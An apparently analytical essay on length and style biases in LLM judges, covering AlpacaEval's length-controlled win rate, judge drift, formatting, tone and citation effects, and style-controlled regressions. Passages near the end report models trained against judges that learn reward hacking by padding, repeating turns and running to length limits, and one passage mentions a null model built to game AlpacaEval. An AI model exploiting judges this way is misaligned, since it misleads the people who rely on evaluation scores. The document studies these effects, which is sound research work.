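
Dubois and colleagues describe the length-controlled rate as an estimate of what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. This aim is narrower than measuring pure quality, so the objection from information is not decisive. They list the wish to compare models at equal length as a simplifying assumption. Statisticians call this kind of estimate a controlled direct effect, because it holds one variable in a causal chain (here, length) fixed and measures the effect that remains.

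Whether that is the right quantity depends on its use. A developer who wants to know if a new training method improved a model or just made it wordier should compare answers of equal length. Someone choosing a chatbot will read its answers at their usual length and may like the extra detail, so a raw win rate based on human votes is more relevant.

The counterfactual is also less precise than it looks in the formula, because a 600-word answer could be cut to 300 words by removing its repetitions or half its facts, and the regression does not distinguish between the two. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that many questions have no well-defined proper length, and instead proposes stating a limit in the instruction and testing whether the model can do well within it.

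### What happens when the judge changes

The length coefficient describes how one judge's verdicts on one model vary with length, so applying it to a different judge could make the scores worse. Suppose, in the invented example, that a benchmark replaces the judge that favours longer answers with the one that penalises them, but keeps the old coefficient of 0.8. The new judge's raw win rate is 49%. Subtracting the old length term of 0.61 from the total of −0.03 leaves −0.64, which gives a corrected rate of 35%. The rate should be 55%, so the raw rate is closer than the corrected one.

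This is a realistic risk, since 2026 judges tend to penalize padding that older ones rewarded. Refitting φ alone isn't enough either, because AlpacaEval's stored instruction difficulties also come from the old judge's verdicts.

Changing a judge's prompt can be enough to make a length correction out of date. AlpacaEval's documentation reports that GPT-4 preferred the longer answer 60%, 70% and 74% of the time when tested with the prompts of three other projects. With AlpacaEval's own prompts, the rates listed by Ecosyste.ms are 65% for GPT-4 Turbo and 79% for Llama 3 70B.

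There seems to be no published study that fits the AlpacaEval regression to several generations of judges on the same answers and compares the length coefficients. A few studies come close:

- Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large judge the same five models. The order of the models was identical, although the win rate of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 ranged from 20.5% to 34.3%. All three judges date from 2023 or 2024, and the paper does not give their length coefficients.
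- *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether judges favour their own answers, fits a separate length term for each judge. Ratings by LLM judges rose with length, both overall and for each aspect of quality that they scored. The length terms were a check on the main result, not a comparison of older and newer judges.
- Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro and three Claude models judge ten newer models on AlpacaEval and two other benchmarks. Ayyagari checked 15 expected results, such as a newer model beating an older one. Twelve held every time Gemini repeated its judgments, but only eight held for every judge that assessed them.

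Length explains little of the disagreement that Ayyagari found. Only two of the 15 results were sensitive to a correction for length. In one, every judge contradicted the expected order, possibly because of length. In the other, the judges disagreed with each other, but not after one of two length adjustments. Refitting the length term would therefore not make most rankings transfer from one judge to another.

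Judges can also differ in leniency. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark scored by a panel of five judges, found differences of up to a third of the range of ability among the tested models. *GIM* can correct for this within its panel, but a new judge must first score the existing answers. A new length correction also requires the judges to score the same answers.

Researchers could compare judges directly at fairly low cost because AlpacaEval has already published answers from more than 120 models. They could have judges from 2023 to 2026 assess the same answers with the same prompt, fit the regression to each judge's verdicts, and report φ with a confidence interval.

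#### One coefficient may not be enough

Refitting corrects a coefficient with the wrong size or sign, but it doesn't help if the judge treats different kinds of length differently. Suppose a judge adds 0.5 to the log-odds (the number inside σ) when an answer is longer because of plausible elaboration, and subtracts 0.5 when it is longer because of repetition. If a model does both about equally often, the fitted coefficient φ will be near zero and the corrected win rate will be close to the raw one. Someone looking at φ would conclude that length doesn't matter to this judge, although it could be affecting many verdicts in both directions.

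The regression also assumes that more length always pushes the verdict the same way. A judge might reward an answer for growing from 100 words to 300 and penalise it for growing to 900. The tanh function lets the effect level off but not reverse. Researchers could check for such a reversal by estimating separate effects for short, medium and long answers, or by adding a measure of repetition to the regression.

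### Which judge AlpacaEval uses, and what other benchmarks do

AlpacaEval's published scores still come from gpt-4-1106-preview, the version of GPT-4 Turbo released in November 2023. OpenAI no longer offers this model through its standard service, and its *Deprecations* page gives the shutdown date as March 2026 in one place and October 2026 in another. Developers can recalculate old scores from stored verdicts, but they can't use the same judge to assess a new model.

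Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a guide to the benchmark, calls it stale. The official leaderboard last changed on 27 December 2024 and contains no models from 2025 or 2026. Its highest length-controlled win rate, 86.46%, belongs to a "null model" built to show that the benchmark can be gamed. The correction deals only with length, so it doesn't prevent other kinds of gaming. The developers added GPT-4.1 as an optional judge in August 2025, but its results are not comparable with the old ones, and OpenAI plans to shut that model down too, in January 2027.

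EvalScope, a general testing toolkit, offers a version of AlpacaEval that does not support the length-controlled win rate. According to its *alpaca eval* page, the default judge is still gpt-4-1106-preview.

The method is still in use. *SP^2DPO* (2026), a study of preference training, reports both raw and length-controlled win rates using the official procedure. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) fits the same regression to labels from its own judge, which is necessary when the judge changes.

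The correction does not always matter. In *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026), the raw and length-controlled win rates agreed within 1 to 2 points. This is unsurprising for translation, where the source text largely determines how long an answer should be, so the result is little evidence about open-ended questions.

Arena-Hard-v2, a newer benchmark of difficult requests, has a built-in length correction. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) explains that the benchmark adds length to the statistical model that turns pairwise verdicts into scores, leaving the answers and verdicts unchanged. The study used this correction to check a training method that controls answer length. The method still outperformed two competing length-control methods after the correction, and a second judge supported the result.

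*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (November 2026) applies the same idea to pointwise scores. Using a third of its open-ended questions, it fits a line to average scores and average lengths under different verbosity conditions to estimate how much the score changes with each extra character. It then adjusts each answer's score according to how far the answer's length is from the median for all ten models, which is 1,151 characters for one set of questions. Adjusted scores cannot fall below zero.

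Deliberately varying verbosity guarantees that each model produces both shorter and longer answers, which AlpacaEval leaves to chance. But a model asked to write more may also add clinically useful details, so the slope can still partly reflect better content.

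## Have newer judges become robust, or do they respond to subtler features that go with length?

Newer judges have largely stopped rewarding plain repetition, but they are not robust in general, because the way an answer is written still affects their verdicts. The three judges from 2025 in Soumik's tests strongly favoured formatted answers over plain ones with the same content. GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model from 2026, made about twice as many errors when the worse answer was the more elaborate one. Judges from 2026 also react to emotional tone and invented citations at least as much as judges from 2024 do. It is less certain that a preference for subtler features has replaced the old preference for length, because hardly anyone has compared older and newer judges on the same tests of formatting or elaboration.

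If newer judges score only content, padding should not affect their scores, and formatting, elaboration and tone should have little effect. If they have instead shifted to subtler cues, padding should raise scores less than it did in 2023, while formatting, elaboration and tone should matter as much as before or more.

These features differ in how closely they are related to length. Elaboration, meaning more explanation, examples and detail, almost always makes an answer longer. Headings and bullet points add few words, but long answers tend to contain more of them. Tone need not be related to length, and a citation adds only a line. Judges' strong reactions to tone and citations are evidence against general robustness, but they are separate biases and do not show that a preference for length persists in another form.

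### The same answer with and without formatting

Soumik tested whether formatting sways judges, using 50 questions, ten each from mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, following instructions and creative writing. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote each answer twice with the same content, once in plain prose and once in markdown, the markup chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold text. Each judge compared every pair in both orders. The score is the share of verdicts for the markdown version minus the share for the prose version, so 0 means no preference.

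| Judge | Released | All questions | Mathematics | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.45 |

The three judges from 2025 have higher scores than the two from 2024, as we would expect if newer judges had shifted towards formatting. Claude Sonnet 4 fits that explanation best, since it slightly preferred the shorter answer on expansion pairs. The two Gemini models favoured the longer answers on those pairs, so formatting has not replaced length for them. No company has both an older and a newer judge in the table, so the difference in scores could be between companies rather than years.

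A preference for formatting is a bias only if it goes beyond what helps readers. To measure what readers prefer, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions of 30 answers, without knowing in advance which slot held the markdown. They picked markdown 57% of the time. Four of the five LLM judges picked it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs, and GPT-4o picked it in 53%. On the table's scale, the human preference would be +0.14, close to GPT-4o's score.

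With so few verdicts, the 95% interval is about 44% to 68% for the human figure and about 56% to 86% for a judge at 73%. Only the judges near the top of the range clearly differ from the two human annotators. The annotators agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, barely more than chance, so a judge's near-unanimous preference for markdown looks excessive.

Some of the preference may still be justified. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown in all 20 of their judgments on mathematics, where putting each step on its own line can make a solution easier to follow. The preference was much weaker for stories, where headings help less.

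Other human data suggest that people like formatting more than Soumik's two annotators did. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features of answers, including list formatting. A language model rewrote each answer to strengthen one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so both versions in a pair had been rewritten. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The models tested preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs. Yet the four reward models among them disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs, the lowest rate for any feature, so people must usually have preferred the list too. In a sample of the data used to train those reward models, human annotators chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had structure.

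The prompt affects judges' preferences for formatting and length differently. When Soumik asked for a step-by-step analysis, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for formatting fell from +0.76 to +0.60 and Claude Sonnet 4's from +0.68 to +0.49. The same kind of prompt moved Claude Sonnet 4 towards the longer answer on expansion pairs. If Claude Sonnet 4 favoured formatting only as a sign of a fuller answer, the two preferences should have moved in the same direction.

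### When the worse answer is more elaborate

Extra detail can make an answer better, so a fair test has to use answers whose correctness is known. RM-Bench does this by pairing a chosen answer with a rejected one at three levels of difficulty. The chosen answer is more elaborate in the easy pairs, the rejected answer is more elaborate in the hard pairs, and neither is more elaborate in the normal pairs. A judge that ignored elaboration would be about equally accurate at all three levels.

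Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, ran 14 typed decision models and three LLM judges without reasoning on 1,350 of these pairs. The table shows the accuracy of five of these models.

| Judge | Chosen answer more elaborate | Normal pairs | Rejected answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 92.2% | 90.6% | 83.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 85.7% | 82.8% | 70.7% |
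| Jev 1.14 | 88.7% | 87.1% | 75.8% |
| Perplexity Decider 1.2 | 92.0% | 84.9% | 68.7% |
| Kev 4B | 87.6% | 80.9% | 61.6% |

GPT-5.6's error rate rises from 7.8% in the table's first column to 16.4% in the last, a gap of about 9 percentage points. The paper also reports larger gaps of 11.3 points for GPT-5.6 and 19.2 points, instead of 15, for Claude Haiku 5.5. These larger figures average over both answer orders, while the table probably uses only one order for these two judges. The typed decision models lost between 12.9 points (Jev 1.14) and 33.1 points (Clef Flash).

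Accuracy does not predict these gaps well. The decision model d1-ultra was right more often than Jev overall (86.8% against 83.9%) but lost more points to elaboration (19.6 against 12.9), so choosing between them by average score would mean choosing the judge that elaboration sways more.

A trusted reference answer almost removes the effect. When Subramanian asked the decision models only whether each answer's conclusion agreed with a reference, Jev's gap shrank from 12.9 points to 0.1, and Kev 4B did slightly better when the rejected answer was the more elaborate one. This suggests that elaboration sways a judge mostly when the judge can't tell which answer is right. In a simple model where the verdict is kq − bℓ, the reference raises k, the ability to detect quality, so the preference b matters less even if it doesn't change.

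Another of Subramanian's tests points the same way. LLM judges used a scale of 1 to 100 to score 16 answers to each of 300 questions, mostly on mathematics, science and code. Within a question, the rank correlation between score and length was between −0.01 and +0.06 for GPT-5.6, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. These 2026 judges showed almost no preference for length on questions with checkable answers. With a coarser scale of 1 to 6, between 10 and 15 of the 16 answers typically shared the top score, and the correlation rose to between +0.09 and +0.17. A weak preference for length may have influenced the few distinctions the judges still made, although longer answers may also have been slightly more complete.

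Subramanian did not test judges from 2023 or 2024 on RM-Bench, so those results can't show whether elaboration has become more important over time. The tests also left out the versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus that reason before answering. "More elaborate" covers both detail and formatting, so the gap may reflect both.

There is evidence from one model, though, of the pattern that a shift from length to subtler features would produce. Lukassen and colleagues cite an earlier test in which Jev did not favor the longer of two answers but lost 8.8 points of accuracy when the rejected answer was more elaborately written, a weakness that a test of length alone would have missed.

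An experiment meant to test padding can also add real detail. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe their length test as adding verbose, uninformative text. Their example starts with a sentence about how exercise helps the heart, muscles and stress. The longer version mentions jogging and cycling, a daily minimum of 30 minutes and the hormone cortisol, which are new details whether or not the user needs them. The three LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, disagreed with people most often on length and on vagueness, a preference for many general claims over a few specific ones. They also chose flattering answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. These judges from 2024 and 2025 therefore responded to several features that a padding test would miss, but the study included no older judges, so we can't tell whether these responses had grown.

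### Tone and invented citations

For tone and citations, Lukassen and colleagues did run judges from 2024 and 2026 on the same prompts. The tone test starts from 150 pairs of correct answers in which one answer is clearer than the other. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote each answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, with instructions to keep its length and conclusion. An angry answer to a question about the price of two cars begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" and gives the right total.

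The citation test adds an invented book, web address or quotation to an answer. The table gives the excess in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Judge | Emotional tone | Citation on the worse answer | Citation on the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17 (14 to 21) | 13 (8 to 18) | 7 (2 to 11) |
| GPT-4o | 30 (27 to 33) | 12 (7 to 18) | 14 (8 to 20) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 38 (35 to 41) | 32 (25 to 40) | 29 (21 to 36) |
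| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29 (26 to 31) | 14 (8 to 20) | 31 (23 to 39) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31 (28 to 33) | 9 (2 to 15) | 35 (27 to 42) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 35 (32 to 38) | 12 (4 to 19) | 29 (21 to 37) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35 (32 to 37) | 12 (6 to 19) | 26 (18 to 35) |

Among the OpenAI models, the reaction to tone grew with each generation, and the three intervals do not overlap. The other judges from 2026 react to tone about as strongly as GPT-4o or more strongly. All five newer judges react more strongly than either older judge to a citation on the better answer.

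Newer judges penalize emotional tone, citations and padding. When the better answer was given an emotional tone, the share of verdicts for it fell by 16 percentage points with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 61 with GPT-4o and 55 to 77 with the 2026 judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded citations, GPT-4o penalized them mildly, and the newer judges penalize them much more. GPT-3.5 Turbo also rewarded padding, while the 2026 judges penalize it. Newer models may have learned to penalize embellishment in general. They would then still be sensitive to style, but in a new direction, which is neither robustness nor a hidden preference for length.

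The judges may be right to impose some of these penalties, including some that aren't for invented sources. A user asking about car prices, for example, doesn't want to be insulted. The tone rewrites could also have made the answers less clear. Lukassen and colleagues found that 90% of the variation in whether a change of tone flipped a verdict came from the item being judged, so some rewrites changed nearly every LLM judge's verdict and others almost none.

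To check whether the rewrites had damaged the content, Subramanian had GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5, both with reasoning, compare each rewritten answer with its original. For every tone, both models judged the substance unchanged in at least 83% of the answers. Restricting the analysis to those answers changed the results by at most a few points, so the effect is probably not due to lost facts. But both models react to tone themselves, and they checked substance rather than clarity.

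Reasoning helped only a little in the same study. When the better answer's tone became angry, GPT-5.6 kept 9% of its verdicts without reasoning and 14% with it. When the tone became sad, it kept 21% without reasoning and 31% with it. When the worse answer became longer, it kept 97% either way. These figures aren't adjusted for verdicts that changed by chance, but chance can't explain differences this large. A judge can therefore keep nearly all its verdicts on CALM's padding test and still reverse most of them when the better answer's tone changes.

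### Style control

Experiments on rewritten answers change one feature at a time. Style control estimates the effects of several features together from ordinary answers, and so can help to show whether judges value formatting for itself or only because formatted answers are longer. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced it for the human votes on Chatbot Arena. Like the length-controlled win rate, it is a logistic regression, but it has four style features instead of one. The probability that model A beats model B is

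P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here β is the strength of a model and z₁ to z₄ are the differences between the two answers in length, lists, headings and bold text. The coefficient γ for each feature measures how much that feature affects votes. To calculate a difference, LMSYS divides it by the total for both answers:

z = (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B)

This makes the difference relative. A 20-token gap gives a z of about 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. LMSYS then rescales the features so that their coefficients are comparable. The model strengths estimated by the regression form the style-controlled ranking.

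LMSYS fitted the regression three times to the same human votes, with different features included:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | not included | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | not included | not included | not included |

With all four features included, a one-unit advantage in length raises a model's chance of beating an equally strong model from 50% to about 56%. A one-unit advantage in lists raises it to less than 51%.

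Adding length to the regression cuts the coefficient for lists by almost three quarters, while adding formatting hardly changes the coefficient for length. Most of the apparent preference for lists among Arena voters therefore came from length, or from whatever else longer answers offered. In contrast, most of Soumik's judges strongly preferred markdown even when it added no content. Formatting itself may influence the 2025 judges more than it influenced Arena voters in 2024, although the two designs are too different to compare directly.

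Small coefficients can still change a model's rank a lot if its style is unusual. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 8th place when only length was controlled for, and to 11th when only formatting was. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th with the length control and to 8th with the formatting control.

#### Fitting it to several generations of judges

Researchers could test for a shift from length to formatting by having judges from 2023 to 2026 vote on the same pairs of answers and fitting a separate set of coefficients to each judge's votes. If judges had shifted, the length coefficient would fall from older to newer judges while the formatting coefficients held steady or rose. If judges had become more robust in general, all of these coefficients would fall. If they had overcorrected, the length coefficient would fall below that of careful human readers, perhaps below zero.

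No one seems to have published such a comparison. Studies have instead applied the method to people. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) does so for votes in a French arena, and corrects for the number of features it tests. *RSI Arena* (2026) does so for two stages of its own voting. Length had a coefficient of 0.169 in the first stage (interval −0.036 to 0.370) and 0.394 in the second (0.242 to 0.559). Bold text mattered in the first stage (0.223) but not in the second (−0.007). Since coefficients vary this much between samples of human votes, a comparison of judges would need many pairs, and every judge would have to see the same ones.

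Raw logistic regression coefficients could mislead, because they measure each preference relative to the randomness in a judge's verdicts. Suppose an older judge has coefficients of 0.3 for length and 0.1 for formatting. A newer judge's preference for length is half as strong and its preference for formatting is the same, but its verdicts are half as noisy. Halving the noise doubles every coefficient, so the newer judge scores 0.3 for length and 0.2 for formatting. It would seem that the preference for length hadn't changed and the preference for formatting had doubled.

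Dividing each coefficient by the spread of the model strengths would help correct for this, since lower noise scales up both. Fitting the same regression to human votes on the same pairs would give a baseline for each judge's coefficients.

The four features don't cover everything that newer judges respond to. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds emoji count and a five-step sentiment scale, from very negative to very positive, to the method, which would capture part of the reaction to tone. Elaboration is harder to measure, because a token count treats a new example and a repeated sentence alike. All of these estimates also come from existing answers rather than experiments. Arena acknowledges that a positive tone may go with better content, and LMSYS makes the same point about length.

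### Does resistance survive training?

The strongest 2026 judges do well on tests with fixed traps. EvalBiasBench is a set of 80 hand-written pairs that Park and colleagues designed to catch biased judges. Subramanian reports that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 chose correctly in 96% to 98% of the pairs, compared with 76% for Claude Haiku 5.5. But a fixed test contains only the traps its designers thought of, and a model in training can find preferences in a judge that no one thought to test.

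A model that LLM judges rate highly is also not necessarily better. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared LLM judges' preferences with more concrete measures of alignment and found no correlation.

The clearest comparison of judges under this kind of pressure comes from *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), which used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small 2024 model, to reward realistic replies. The trained models produced very long replies, repeated earlier turns word for word, reaffirmed details unnecessarily and asked needless questions. Filters stopped some of these behaviors, but a reward based on length led to new ones. All of these behaviors worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much more capable judge.

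This is limited evidence that capability helps. The models had learned to get high scores from the small judge, and habits that exploit one judge may not work on another. The researchers did not train against Claude Opus 4.5 because of the cost, but doing so might have revealed weaknesses in that judge too.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on PRBench, a set of legal and financial questions, and answers grew longer whichever judge supplied the reward. Average length rose from about 1,900 tokens on legal questions and 2,400 on financial ones to about 4,900, just below the limit of 5,000. By the end of training, the limit cut off between 35% and 96% of answers, depending on the run. With GPT-OSS-120B judging financial questions, the share of answers cut off rose from 9% to 96%.

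Answers grew longer under every judge, so differences in the judges' accuracy can't be the main cause. The runs shared the same reward and length setup, and none had an effective penalty for drifting away from the original model. An answer can also meet more marking criteria by covering more points, so even an unbiased judge may reward longer answers. But the answers kept growing until they reached the length limit, and an answer cut off mid-sentence doesn't meet a legal client's needs.

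The opposite happened in one case from the same study. When LFM2 24B judged medical answers by the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, their average length fell from 808 tokens to about one token within 40 training steps, and Qwen3 1.7B scored lower than it had before training. The cause is unclear, but it shows that training on a judge's reward can fail to preserve even minimal content.

Controlling length separately can prevent the growth. *How2Everything* (2026) trained models to write how-to instructions, using its own judge, How2Judge, for the main reward. Without a length reward, answers became 1.34 to 1.53 times as long as the reference answers, and the models made large apparent gains on the benchmark. With a reward for staying close to the reference length, the ratio remained about 1.0. The training gains held when GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the answers instead. This check seems to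 cover only the models trained with the length reward, so it does not show whether the stronger judges would have rewarded the longer answers.

But penalizing length can also remove useful text. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trained a model with rewards based on marking criteria, which raised its score on the benchmark CL-bench from 22.8 to 24.6 and made its reasoning and answers much longer. The researchers suspected reward hacking and added a penalty for long reasoning. Average reasoning length then fell from 10,481 tokens to 4,012 and average answer length from 2,569 to 1,754, but the score dropped to 20.9, below the original 22.8. Some of the extra text had apparently helped the model solve the tasks, so not all growth in length during training should be attributed to a judge's length bias.

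These results concern only length, and they leave open whether formatting and elaboration would grow instead once padding stopped raising scores. Also, Qwen2.5-3B, GPT-OSS-120B and LFM2 24B are not among the judges that Lukassen and colleagues found to punish padding. A direct test would train one copy of a model against an older judge and another against a newer judge that punishes padding, with no separate length reward, and count tokens, repeated sentences, headings and list items at regular intervals. If the newer judge is just swayed by subtler cues, the second copy should learn to avoid repetition but add more structure and detail than human readers find useful. If the newer judge overcorrects, that copy's answers should become shorter and start to leave out things that readers need.
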